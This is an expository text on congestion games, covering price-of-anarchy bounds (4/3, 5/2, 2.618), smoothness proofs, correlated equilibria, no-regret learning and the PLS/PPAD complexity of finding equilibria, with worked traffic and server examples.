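The worst case is again a pair of roads, with the narrow one now taking x^d hours. For d = 4, everyone takes an hour in equilibrium. A planner would move about a third of the drivers to the wide road, which would cut the trip on the narrow road to 12 minutes. The equilibrium is bad because the last third of the drivers cause most of the delay, but none of them would save time by switching roads.

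No single bound covers all cost functions, since the ratio grows without limit as d rises. However, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that for any continuous, non-decreasing costs, the equilibrium costs no more than the best routing of twice as much traffic, a result recounted in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005).

### The 5/2 bound for whole players

The price of anarchy is higher in atomic games, where a player who moves adds a whole unit to the load. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* (2005) that the worst ratio for pure equilibria is 5/2 when costs are affine and players have equal weights. Awerbuch and colleagues proved the same result independently that year.

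The proof is easiest to follow when the cost of each resource equals its load. A resource with n users then contributes n² to the social cost. Let n_r be the load on resource r in an equilibrium and m_r its load in the best outcome.

1. No player gains by switching to the strategy they have in the best outcome. If they did switch, each resource in that strategy would have at most n_r + 1 users. So the player's equilibrium cost is at most the sum of n_r + 1 over those resources.
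2. Add up these inequalities for all the players. Resource r appears once for each of its m_r users in the best outcome, so the sum of n_r² is at most the sum of m_r(n_r + 1).
3. For any nonnegative integers y and z, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². With y = m_r and z = n_r, this makes the equilibrium's social cost at most 5/3 of the best social cost plus 1/3 of itself.
4. Two thirds of the equilibrium's cost is therefore at most 5/3 of the best cost, and the ratio is at most 5/2.

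We can check the inequality in step 3 by multiplying it by 3 and rewriting it as 5y² + z² − 3y(z + 1) ≥ 0. If y = 0, the left side is z². If y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is never negative when z is an integer. If y is 2 or more, the left side is lowest at z = 3y/2, where it equals y(11y/4 − 3), which is positive. The same proof works for any affine costs with nonnegative coefficients.

Equality holds when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2. A game that reaches 5/2 therefore has one player on each resource in the best outcome and one or two in the equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias constructed such a game with three players and six resources, each with a cost equal to its load.

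| Player | Short strategy | Long strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1, g1 | h2, h3, g2 |
| 2 | h2, g2 | h1, h3, g3 |
| 3 | h3, g3 | h1, h2, g1 |

If everyone plays the short strategy, no two players share a resource and each player's cost is 2. If everyone plays the long strategy, each h resource has two users and each g resource has one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who switches to the short strategy becomes the third user of an h resource and the second user of a g resource, so their cost is still 3 + 2 = 5. Everyone playing long is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 5/2. Everyone playing short is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

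Adding players does not by itself bring the ratio back towards 4/3. When all N players have the same strategies to choose from, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that the worst ratio is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which rises towards 5/2 as N grows. In their example, the number of resources grows with the number of players, so no resource ever has more than two users in equilibrium. The extra unit in step 1 matters less only when many players share each resource.

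The price of anarchy also depends on the choice of social cost. Suppose a road has ten stretches in a row, and each driver's cost on a stretch equals the number of drivers on it. One driver has to travel the whole road. Each stretch also has nine local drivers who need to cover only that stretch, and each of them has a private detour with a cost of 10. If all the locals stay on the road, every stretch has a load of 10. This is an equilibrium, because a local who left would still have a cost of 10. The long-distance driver's cost is 100. If all the locals took their detours, every driver's cost would be 10. The highest individual cost in the equilibrium is therefore ten times the optimum, but the total cost is only about 10% higher than with the detours, at 1,000 instead of 910. For the highest individual cost, the price of anarchy in affine games grows in proportion to the square root of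 the number of players. If all players have the same strategies, it is at most 5/2.

With polynomial costs of degree d, the price of anarchy grows like d raised to a power proportional to d in atomic games, but only like d / ln d in nonatomic games.

Step 1 applies the equilibrium condition only once for each player, and the smoothness framework uses this to extend the bound to other kinds of equilibrium.

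### Players of different weights

For weighted players with affine costs, the worst ratio is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. Here the social cost counts each player's cost in proportion to their weight. Awerbuch and colleagues proved this with a similar argument. If player i has weight w_i, switching to their strategy in the best outcome would cost them at most the sum of n_r + w_i over the resources in that strategy. Multiplying by w_i and summing over the players gives Σ n_r² ≤ Σ n_r·m_r + Σ m_r².

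By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of n_r·m_r is at most the square root of the product of the equilibrium's cost and the best cost. If R is the price of anarchy, dividing everything by the best cost gives R ≤ √R + 1. So √R is at most the golden ratio, about 1.618, and R is at most its square, about 2.618. The same bound holds for mixed equilibria.

A small road network reaches this bound. Take three towns, U, V and W. The roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each have a cost equal to their load, and the roads back to U are free. One driver travels from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. If all four have weight 1 and take the direct road, each has a cost of 1 and the total cost is 4.

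In another equilibrium, every driver goes through the third town. The driver from U to V, for instance, shares the road to W with the driver who came from V, then has the road from W to V alone, for a cost of 2 + 1 = 3. Driving directly would also cost 3, because two other drivers are on that road. The drivers from U each have a cost of 3 and the other two each have a cost of 2, so the total is 10 and the ratio is 5/2. If the drivers from U each have weight 1.618, the same detours are still an equilibrium and the ratio rises to 2.618.

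The figures 2.5 and 2.618 are for games in which every player knows the whole game. Roughgarden (2014) starts from them in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* and asks what happens when players have private information.

### How good is the best equilibrium?

When costs equal loads, the potential function gives a bound of 2 on the price of stability. Let A be the outcome with the lowest potential, which is always a pure equilibrium, and let P be the outcome with the lowest social cost. A resource with n users adds n(n + 1)/2 to the potential and n² to the social cost, so the potential is always between half the social cost and the full social cost. The social cost of A is therefore at most twice its potential, which is at most twice the potential of P, which is at most twice the social cost of P. The best equilibrium costs no more than A, so it costs at most twice as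 much as P.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, reduced this to 1.6 by using the equilibrium condition as well. With n_r and m_r as the loads in A and P, two inequalities hold:

- Since A has the lowest potential, the sum of n_r² + n_r is at most the sum of m_r² + m_r.
- Since A is an equilibrium, the sum of n_r² is at most the sum of m_r(n_r + 1), as in the 5/2 proof.

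Adding them shows that twice the cost of A is at most the sum of m_r² + m_r·n_r + 2m_r − n_r. For nonnegative integers, m·n + 2m − n is at most n²/8 + 2m². Twice the cost of A is therefore at most an eighth of the cost of A plus three times the cost of P, so the cost of A is at most 8/5 times the cost of P. The bound holds for all affine costs with nonnegative coefficients.

The same paper gives a family of games whose ratio approaches 1 + √3/3, or about 1.577, as the number of players grows. Each player in these games has one strategy that is best whatever the others do, so choosing among equilibria cannot improve the outcome. *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, 2010) proves a matching upper bound.

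Choosing the best equilibrium thus reduces the worst-case loss in affine games from 150% to about 58%, but it may not reduce the highest individual cost at all. In the example of the road with ten stretches, suppose each detour has a cost slightly above 10. Every local driver then does best to stay on the road, whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium the long-distance driver has a cost of 100.

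### When each player picks one resource

Players in the 5/2 example each use two or three resources. The loss is much smaller when each player picks one resource and can choose any of them. For this case, *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (Fotakis, 2008) cites proofs that the price of anarchy is 4/3 with linear costs (Lücking and colleagues) and at most d + 1 with polynomial costs of degree d (Gairing and colleagues).

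An atomic version of Pigou's example has a price of anarchy of 4/3. Suppose the cost of one road equals the number of drivers on it, and the cost of the other is always 2. If two drivers both take the first road, each has a cost of 2, for a total of 4, and neither gains by switching. If one of them took the second road, the total would be 3. The ratio cannot go much higher because every player has the same options, so nobody can be stuck on a crowded resource while one with a much lower cost is available.

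Players who can use only some of the resources don't have this protection. Awerbuch and colleagues describe a family of such games. A small one has four jobs and five servers, and each job's cost is the number of jobs on its server. Jobs 1 and 2 can run on any server, but jobs 3 and 4 can run only on servers 3, 4 and 5. Suppose job 1 is on server 3, job 2 is on server 4, and jobs 3 and 4 share server 5. Jobs 3 and 4 each have a cost of 2, which would stay the same if either moved to server 3 or 4. Jobs 1 and 2 each have a cost of 1, so they gain nothing by moving to servers 1 and 2, which are empty. The total cost is 6, but it would be 4 if jobs 1 and 2 used the empty servers and jobs 3 and 4 used separate servers. The ratio is 3/2, and it approaches 2 in larger games of the same kind.

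If the cost is instead the load raised to the power d, the ratio in this family grows at least as fast as d^(d/2), far above the limit of d + 1 when everyone has the same choices. Under fairly general cost functions, limiting each player to a single resource does not improve the ratio compared with general congestion games if players have different weights or can choose from different sets of resources.

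Restrictions also matter if the social cost is the highest ratio of load to speed on any link. Gairing gives the following bounds for pure equilibria among players of different weights on m links.

| Links | Which links a player can use | Worst ratio for the fullest link |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Any | 2 − 2/(m + 1) |
| Identical | Only some | Grows like log m / log log m |
| Different speeds | Any | Grows like log m / log log m |
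| Different speeds | Only some | Between m − 1 and m |

With 100 links of different speeds and restricted choices, a pure equilibrium can therefore be about 100 times as bad as the best assignment by this measure. With 100 identical links that everyone can use, it is always less than twice as bad.

### Equilibria that are only approximate

All these bounds assume that players switch whenever they can save anything at all. Real drivers may not notice a small difference, or may follow a navigation app whose route is slightly slower than the best one. Cheng and Jiang work out how much this tolerance can change the social cost of nonatomic games. They let each driver's route cost up to 1 + ε times as much as the cheapest one available, and compare the resulting social cost with that of an exact equilibrium rather than the optimum.

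The main example is a chain of ten Pigou networks carrying one unit of traffic. At each stage, a driver chooses between a road whose delay equals its load and a road whose delay is always 1. In equilibrium everyone takes the first road at every stage, so each driver's total delay is 10.

Now suppose that each driver takes the constant road at exactly one stage, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each. The other road at each stage then carries 0.9 units and takes 0.9 units of time. A driver spends 1 at one stage and 0.9 at each of the other nine, for a total of 9.1. The fastest route avoids the constant roads and takes 9. Every driver's route is therefore about 1.1% slower than the fastest, but each driver spends 9% less time travelling than in equilibrium. The saving is much larger than the tolerance because a driver loses 0.1 at one stage by not taking the faster road, but saves 0.1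 relative to equilibrium at each of the other nine, where other drivers have taken the constant road.

In a single Pigou network, a tolerance of 1% saves only about 1%. Cheng and Jiang prove that with polynomial costs of degree d, the social cost can fall or rise by a fraction of about √(dε) when the tolerance ε is small, however many resources there are. They give the exact limits for every ε and construct games that reach them. For linear costs, the chain of ten is the best possible at its level of tolerance. With fourth-power costs, the limit on the saving is about 17% at a tolerance of 1%.

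Tolerance can also make things worse. With linear costs, a tolerance of 1.1% can raise the social cost by almost 12% in some games. Unlike the price of anarchy, the effect of tolerance depends on the layout of the network. In a series-parallel network with one origin and one destination, a tolerance of ε can raise the cost by at most a fraction ε, according to an earlier result by Kleer and Schäfer, and lower it by at most about hε, where h is the largest number of roads on any route. The chain of ten is such a network, so a tolerance of 1.1% can lower its social cost by 9% but raise it by at most 1.1%. In Braess's network and larger networks like it, the cost can rise or fall by a fraction of order √ε, even though no route has more than three roads.

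These savings require somebody to coordinate the drivers. In the chain, any driver could cut their own time from 9.1 to 9, and the pattern holds only if none of them does. Cheng and Jiang suggest that routing platforms could use drivers' tolerance to steer traffic this way. With linear costs, the price of anarchy is 4/3, so tolerance can save at most 25%. In some games, the full 25% is possible once drivers accept routes 50% slower than the fastest.

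## Why does one proof cover many kinds of equilibrium?

The proofs of the 4/3 and 5/2 bounds use the equilibrium condition only once for each player. The rest is arithmetic that holds for any loads. Roughgarden (2015) built a general method on this observation in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, and showed that such a proof also covers players who randomise, follow a common signal or never settle on a choice.

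### Smooth games

Take any two outcomes of a game, s and b. Starting from s, ask what player i would pay if they alone switched to their strategy in b while everyone else stayed put. Call this cost C_i(b_i, s_−i), and let C(s) be the social cost of s. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s and b,

sum over all players i of C_i(b_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(b) + μ·C(s)

The same λ > 0 and μ < 1 must work for every pair of outcomes. Let s be a pure equilibrium and b the best outcome.

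1. C(s) is the sum of the players' costs C_i(s), by definition.
2. Each C_i(s) is at most C_i(b_i, s_−i), because player i cannot gain by switching alone. Only this step uses the equilibrium.
3. The sum of the costs C_i(b_i, s_−i) is at most λ·C(b) + μ·C(s), because the game is smooth.

So C(s) ≤ λ·C(b) + μ·C(s), and the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

The earlier proofs for affine costs already contain the constants λ and μ, where λ multiplies the best outcome's cost and μ multiplies the equilibrium's own cost. In atomic games λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and in nonatomic games λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. Under a mild condition on the costs, λ = 1 is always the best choice in nonatomic games. Roughgarden suggests that this is why early work on nonatomic games did not lead to a definition with two parameters.

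Small changes to step 2 give further results. If players accept costs up to 1 + ε times what they could get by switching, the bound becomes (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)). For atomic games with affine costs, a tolerance of 10% raises it from 2.5 to about 2.89. For the same games, let b be the best outcome when every player has a twin, and compare each player's cost in a pure equilibrium s with the cost of switching to each twin's strategy in b. This gives 2C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(b) + (1/3)C(s), so the total cost of a pure equilibrium is at most that of the best outcome for twice as many players.

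### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Two drivers reach a crossing from different directions, and each can stop or go. This is a congestion game in which stopping always costs a driver 1, while going costs 0 if the other driver stops and 101 each if both go. These costs restate the payoffs in a lecture by Roth (2025), *Correlated Equilibria*.

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver goes and the other stops. The total cost is 1, but the same driver always waits. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/101 and has an expected cost of 1, and they crash about once in 10,000 meetings. A traffic light does better by giving green to one driver at random and red to the other, so the total cost is always 1 and each driver's average cost is 1/2. Both drivers want to obey, since each knows that the other has the opposite light. They could not produce this pattern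 by randomising independently.

The traffic light is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. A mediator draws one outcome from it and privately recommends to each player their action in that outcome. Given their recommendation, no player can lower their expected cost by doing something else if the others follow theirs. A mixed Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' recommendations are independent.

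In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides before hearing the recommendation whether to follow it or commit to one fixed choice, and no player gains by committing. With two choices per player, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide, because committing to "go" changes a driver's behaviour only when the light is red. With more choices they can differ, as in Roughgarden's example with four players and six servers, numbered 0 to 5, where each server's cost equals its load.

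A coin toss selects either the even or the odd servers. One of the three selected servers, chosen at random, gets two players and the other two get one each, with the players assigned at random. A player who follows the recommendation has an expected cost of 1.5. A player who commits to server 3 in advance also has an expected cost of 1.5, because that server is empty half the time and otherwise has one other player on average. But a player who is told to use server 2 knows that server 3 is empty and could switch to it for a cost of 1. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

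Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, every mixed equilibrium is correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated. The worst ratio therefore cannot fall as the set of equilibria grows. At the crossing, it is 1 for pure equilibria and 2 for mixed ones. Roughgarden uses such a game, Chicken, to explain why no theorem can extend bounds from pure to mixed equilibria in every game.

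### Extending the bound

Smooth games allow such a theorem. Suppose a game is (λ, μ)-smooth, s is an outcome drawn from a coarse correlated equilibrium, and b is the best outcome.

1. Player i would not gain by committing to b_i in advance, so their expected cost is at most the expected value of C_i(b_i, s_−i).
2. Adding this up over the players, the expected social cost is at most the expected sum of the costs C_i(b_i, s_−i).
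3. Whatever outcome s is drawn, this sum is at most λ·C(b) + μ·C(s). Smoothness guarantees this for every outcome, so it does not matter that s itself may not be an equilibrium.
4. Taking averages, the expected social cost is at most λ·C(b) plus μ times itself. The ratio is again at most λ/(1 − μ).

The 5/2 bound therefore holds for the mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of every atomic game with affine costs. The theorem also explains why researchers could bound the price of anarchy in weighted games without knowing whether a pure equilibrium exists. The game with the lorry and the motorcycle has no pure equilibrium, but a smoothness bound still applies to its mixed equilibrium. In nonatomic games the extension adds nothing, because all coarse correlated equilibria have the same social cost.

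### Players who never settle

A player's regret is how much less they would have paid on average with the best single fixed choice. Suppose that the players meet every day, and replace the expected values in the proof with averages over the days. The same steps then show that the average social cost is at most

λ/(1 − μ) times the best social cost, plus the sum of the players' regrets divided by (1 − μ)

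With affine costs in an atomic game, the bound is 2.5 times the best cost plus 1.5 times the total regret. If every player's regret shrinks towards zero, as several simple learning rules guarantee, so does the second term. This doesn't require the players to settle on one outcome. They could cycle forever through the outcomes in the six-server example, and no player would have positive regret over a full cycle.

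Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues had already studied such sequences in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008). Their price of total anarchy is the worst ratio of average social cost to the lowest possible social cost when every player's regret vanishes. It is at least the price of anarchy, since no player has regret at an equilibrium. They proved that it is also 5/2 for atomic games with affine costs.

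Their results also show how much depends on measuring social cost by the sum of the players' costs. Suppose 100 players share 100 identical links and are divided into ten teams of ten. Each day one team crowds onto a single link while the other 90 players have a link each. The teams take turns, and the positions rotate so that every player spends equal time on every link. A player's cost is 10 on one day in ten and 1 on the others, an average of 1.9. Always using the same link would cost 1.99 on average, so no player has regret.

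The total cost is 190 a day, compared with 100 if every player had a separate link. But the fullest link always carries ten players instead of one. Blum and colleagues proved that the price of total anarchy for the load on the fullest of n links grows at least like √n. For mixed equilibria, the corresponding ratio grows only like log n / log log n.

Players with low regret can also behave strangely. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct learning rules with vanishing regret that converge to coarse correlated equilibria in which every outcome involves strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. The efficiency bound still holds in smooth games, but it is little evidence that the players are behaving sensibly.

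### When the bound is exact

Roughgarden showed that, for congestion games as a class, a proof that covers all these kinds of behaviour can still give the best possible bound for pure equilibria. For any set of nonnegative, non-decreasing cost functions, the smallest λ/(1 − μ) that works for all the congestion games using them equals the highest price of anarchy for pure equilibria among those games, or the limit it approaches if no game reaches it. He calls such a class of games tight.

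Since costs add up over resources, it is enough to find λ and μ such that c(x + 1)·y ≤ λ·c(y)·y + μ·c(x)·x for every cost function c and all whole-number loads x and y. When cost equals load, three cases matter:

| Load x | Load y | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | λ ≥ 1 |
| 1 | 1 | λ + μ ≥ 2 |
| 2 | 1 | λ + 4μ ≥ 3 |

The ratio λ/(1 − μ) is smallest where the last two conditions hold with equality, at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The loads in these two conditions are exactly those on the g and h resources in the worst game, the three-player game that reaches 5/2. For other cost functions, Roughgarden generally arranges the resources in two rings, one for each binding condition, and lets each player choose between two sets of neighbouring resources on the rings. According to *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (2014), Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden extended the result to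 weighted games.

The theorem needs the whole class of games, with no limit on which strategies players may have. For example, the class of resource selection games in which everyone can use every resource is not tight. With affine costs, the worst ratio for pure equilibria is 4/3, but choosing at random among the six servers is a mixed equilibrium that costs 6 instead of 4. A smoothness bound also has to cover that equilibrium, so no smoothness proof can give a bound of 4/3.

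The 5/2 bound also requires the affine costs to have nonnegative coefficients. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded if the constant terms can be negative, even when all the costs players face are positive. For example, if each resource in the three-player game costs its load minus 0.9, the long strategies are still an equilibrium, and each player's cost is 2.3. With the short strategies it would be 0.2, so the ratio is 11.5.

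Their other objection is that the equilibria that make the bounds exact are unstable. In the original three-player game, a player who expects both of the others to play long is indifferent between long and short, but short is strictly better if there is any chance that one of them will play short. Learning players would therefore be unlikely to stay at the equilibrium that gives 5/2, so the bound is correct but a poor forecast.

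### Where smoothness falls short

A smoothness bound applies equally to every equilibrium of a game, so it cannot give a separate bound on the price of stability. Roughgarden's explanation is that it is hard for a general proof to use the assumption that an equilibrium is the best one.

The bound can also be far too high for an individual game. At the crossing, let b be the outcome in which driver 1 stops and driver 2 goes, and let s be the reverse. If only driver 1 switched from s, driver 1 would pay 1. If only driver 2 switched, both drivers would be going and driver 2 would pay 101. These costs total 102, while C(s) and C(b) are both 1, so λ + μ must be at least 102. A negative μ doesn't help, because the outcome in which both drivers go then requires a larger λ. The best smoothness bound is therefore 102, but no coarse correlated equilibrium costs more than 2, since each driver can guarantee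 a cost of 1 by always stopping.

Nadav and Roughgarden explain such gaps in *The Limits of Smoothness*. They prove that the best smoothness bound is exactly the worst ratio over a larger set of distributions, in which only the sum of the players' regrets for not playing their part in b has to be zero or less. One player's large regret can then be offset by another's negative regret. At the crossing, this set includes a distribution in which both drivers go about half the time and only driver 1 goes the rest of the time. Driver 1 would be much better off always stopping, but driver 2 has enough negative regret to offset this, because going when driver 1 does would cause a crash.

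### Linear programming as an alternative

Finding the worst coarse correlated equilibrium of a game is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here the quantity is the expected social cost, the unknowns are the probabilities of the outcomes, and there is one constraint for each player and each fixed choice that player could commit to. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem of finding weights on its constraints. Any weights that satisfy the dual give an upper bound on the expected social cost at equilibrium, and the best weights give its exact maximum.

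A smoothness proof restricts the choice of weights. It puts the same weight, 1/(1 − μ), on every player's constraint about switching to b_i, and zero on all the others. At the crossing, putting a weight of 1 on each driver's constraint about always stopping gives a better bound. These constraints imply that neither driver's expected cost exceeds 1, so the total is at most 2, which the mixed equilibrium attains.

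*A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions* (2011) applies the approach to weighted congestion games, and to the best equilibrium as well as the worst when linear constraints can describe it. *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (Nguyen, 2017) uses duality to recover smoothness bounds and to prove some that smoothness cannot give.

A program that covers a whole family of games can be hard to solve because the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of players. Smaller programs are easier to solve but may be less accurate. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) compares two programs for affine games with at most two players. The smaller one gives an upper bound of 5/2 on the price of anarchy, while the larger one gives the exact value, 2. The exact value is lower because the three-player game that reaches 5/2 depends on a deviating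 player becoming the third user of a resource, which cannot happen with two players.

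## How do players reach an equilibrium, and how long does it take?

The price of anarchy describes players who are already at an equilibrium. Rosenthal's potential guarantees that players will reach one if they move one at a time and only to lower their own cost. Players who each pick a single resource settle quickly, but those who pick sets of resources may need exponentially many moves, and even a computer that knows the whole game may not find an equilibrium any faster. If all players adjust at the same time, they may never settle, even with only two roads.

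### One move at a time

The four drivers reach their equilibrium after at most three improving moves, wherever they start. In other games, such as one with costs measured in microseconds, the potential could be in the billions while each move lowers it by only 1.

For resource selection games, *Fast and Compact* (Ieong, McGrew and colleagues, 2005) gets round this by replacing costs with their ranks. Each player uses one resource, so players deciding whether to move only need to know which of two costs is lower. We can therefore replace the lowest cost anywhere in the game with 1, the next lowest with 2, and so on, without changing any player's decisions. With n players and k resources, the game has at most nk different costs, so no cost is now higher than nk. The potential is a sum of n such costs, so it is at most n²k. Each improving move lowers it by at least 1, so the players reach an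 equilibrium after at most n²k moves.

The limit for the four drivers is 32 moves. It applies to all improving moves, not just best responses, whether costs rise or fall with the load. The true worst case is not far below it. Ieong and colleagues found games in which a sequence of improving moves is on the order of n^(3/2)·k moves long. In other games, every sequence of best responses from a certain start has a length on the order of n² or nk, whichever is smaller.

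An equilibrium that players reach quickly can still be a poor one. With arbitrary cost functions, best responses can end at an equilibrium that costs about nk times the optimum. A planner can do better by computing the lowest-cost equilibrium, and Ieong and colleagues give an algorithm that does this in polynomial time, with a running time that grows no faster than n⁶k⁵.

The ranking trick can fail when players use more than one resource. Suppose four resources would cost a player 1, 2, 3 and 10. One route uses the resources costing 1 and 10, for a total of 11, and a second route uses the other two, for a total of 5. A player on the first route gains by switching to the second. Replacing each cost with its rank turns the 10 into a 4 and makes both totals 5, so the ranks don't reflect this gain.

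If the player could instead take any two of the four resources, the best response would be to take the two cheapest, which can be identified from the order of the costs alone. Moving there from any worse pair lowers the sum of the ranks by at least 1. More generally, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (2006) that best responses reach an equilibrium in polynomially many moves whenever each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. The ranking argument limits the number of moves to n²k times the number of resources that each player uses. The argument requires best responses, because a player making some other improving move might swap the resources costing 1 and 10 for those costing 2 and 3, which leaves the sum of the ranks unchanged.

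### PLS and the hardness of pure equilibria

*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) shows that in general congestion games, some starting points are exponentially many improving moves away from every equilibrium. Its main result is evidence that a computer cannot find an equilibrium quickly by other methods either.

The result concerns a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem in this class asks for a solution that no small change can improve. A computer must be able to quickly produce a first solution, score any solution, and either find a small change that improves it or confirm that there is none. Finding a pure equilibrium fits this description. A solution is a choice of strategy for every player, a small change is a switch by one player, and the score is the potential. Every PLS problem has an answer, since the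 score cannot improve forever, but the number of improvements may be exponential. A PLS-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PLS, and nobody has found such an algorithm.

Fabrikant and colleagues start from a problem already known to be PLS-complete. In an everyday version, a teacher has to put every pupil on the red team or the blue team. Certain trios of pupils cause trouble if all three are on the same team, and each trio has a weight that measures how much trouble it causes. The teacher wants a division in which moving any one pupil would not reduce the total trouble.

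This becomes a congestion game if the pupils are the players and every trio has a red resource and a blue resource. A pupil who joins a team uses that team's resource for each of their trios. A resource is free for one or two users and costs each user the trio's weight when there are three. A pupil's cost is then the trouble from their trios, and a pupil who lowers it by switching teams lowers the total trouble by the same amount. Every pure equilibrium is therefore a division of the kind the teacher wants, so an algorithm that finds pure equilibria would also solve the teacher's problem.

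The problem remains PLS-complete when all the players have the same strategies. Fabrikant and colleagues prove this by assigning each pupil a different ticket, adding it to all of that pupil's strategies, and letting every player choose any strategy. A ticket costs nothing if one player holds it and a very large amount if two or more do. At equilibrium each ticket has exactly one holder, so one player takes each pupil's role. The problem is also PLS-complete for road networks in which players have different origins and destinations, but the proof is much longer.

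An equilibrium is easier to find in road networks where everybody makes the same trip. Each road can be replaced with n parallel lanes that hold one driver each, where the first lane costs c(1), the second c(2) and so on. The lowest-cost way to send n drivers through these lanes has the lowest potential and is therefore an equilibrium. Standard algorithms for network flows can find it in polynomial time. In the four-driver game, road A becomes lanes costing 1, 2, 3 and 4, and road B becomes lanes costing 3, 4, 5 and 6. The four lowest-cost lanes cost 1, 2, 3 and 3, which puts three drivers on A and one on B. Finding an equilibrium is also manageable for divisible traffic, even with many origins and destinations, because the potential is convex and so every local minimum is a global minimum.

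The difficulty of computing an equilibrium has some bearing on whether drivers can reach one, because their adjustments are a kind of algorithm. Piliouras and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." But PLS-completeness describes the hardest games in a class, and a city's road network need not be one of them.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

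Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008) that letting players stop once the remaining savings are small doesn't help in general. For any fixed α above 1, finding an outcome in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of α is still PLS-complete. Getting close to a local minimum of the potential is easy, but it isn't enough, because a player with a small cost could still cut it to a tenth without much effect on the potential.

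Scheder and Tantow give a much shorter proof in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems* (2025). Their players are yes-or-no variables, and their resources are conditions on up to four variables. Each condition lists a value for each of its variables and is satisfied if at least one variable has its listed value. A player uses the conditions that their current value does not satisfy, and a condition costs nothing unless it is violated. For α = 2, the violated conditions cost 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Suppose a player's switch satisfies a violated condition costing 27 and affects no higher-cost condition. Even if the switch violates every lower-cost condition, the player's new cost is at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, which is less than half of 27. So any switch that lowers a player's cost more than halves it, and an approximate equilibrium is no easier to find than an exact one.

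In this proof, each player has only two strategies and no resource has more than four users. Scheder and Tantow also replace the abrupt costs with polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, but the polynomials' degree has to grow with the number of conditions.

With polynomials of a fixed degree, approximation is possible. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, find an approximate equilibrium for linear costs with a factor of 2 + ε, for any small ε, in polynomial time. Their algorithm coordinates ordinary best responses:

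1. Work out what each player would pay if nobody else were playing, and start everyone on the strategy that achieves this.
2. Sort the players into blocks by this cost, with a large gap between the costs at the top of one block and the top of the next.
3. Let the players in the most expensive block move if they can cut their cost by a factor of slightly more than 2, and let those in the next block move if they can cut it by a factor of slightly more than 1. Continue until none of them can.
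4. Freeze the most expensive block and repeat step 3 with the next two blocks, and so on down the list.

Later moves must not give the frozen players a reason to move again. By the time a block becomes the high-cost one, its players are already close to an equilibrium among themselves. With linear costs, the potential of such an outcome is at most about twice the lowest possible, so the players' later moves can change it by only a limited amount. The factor of 2 comes from this bound. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) lowers the factor to 1.61 + ε by having players respond to modified costs while the algorithm runs.

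Players who all have the same strategies to choose from can find an approximate equilibrium without a coordinator. Chien and Sinclair showed this for games in which one more user multiplies a resource's cost by at most some factor β. *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, by Skopalik and Vöcking, gives Chien and Sinclair's bound for networks with n players as order nβ·log(nD)/ε moves, where D is the highest possible delay and players move only if they cut their delay by a fraction ε or more. When players have different strategies, Skopalik and Vöcking found games that satisfy the same assumption but in which every sequence of substantial improvements from a certain start to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long.

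Players can reach a low social cost long before they reach an equilibrium. Caragiannis and Fanelli's paper cites a proof that, with linear costs, players reach an outcome whose social cost is within a constant factor of the optimum after a nearly linear number of best responses, as long as each player gets a turn often enough.

### Does randomising make the search easier?

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium, so finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one, and it might be easier. In general games, finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems no harder than finding a fixed point of a continuous function, which is a point the function maps to itself. In congestion games, the problem is in both PPAD and PLS.

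Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a (possibly mixed) Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, meaning it is among the hardest problems that belong to both classes. Their proof uses gradient descent, which lowers a function by repeatedly taking small steps downhill. Finding a point where gradient descent stops, to exponential precision, is also complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, and they showed how to turn any such gradient descent problem into a congestion game.

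If we negate the function, players try to maximise it. Two players each choose one coordinate of a point x, and both receive the function's value at x. If neither randomises, an equilibrium is a point where no small step increases the value. If they randomise, their choices may be spread over points that do not resemble such a point.

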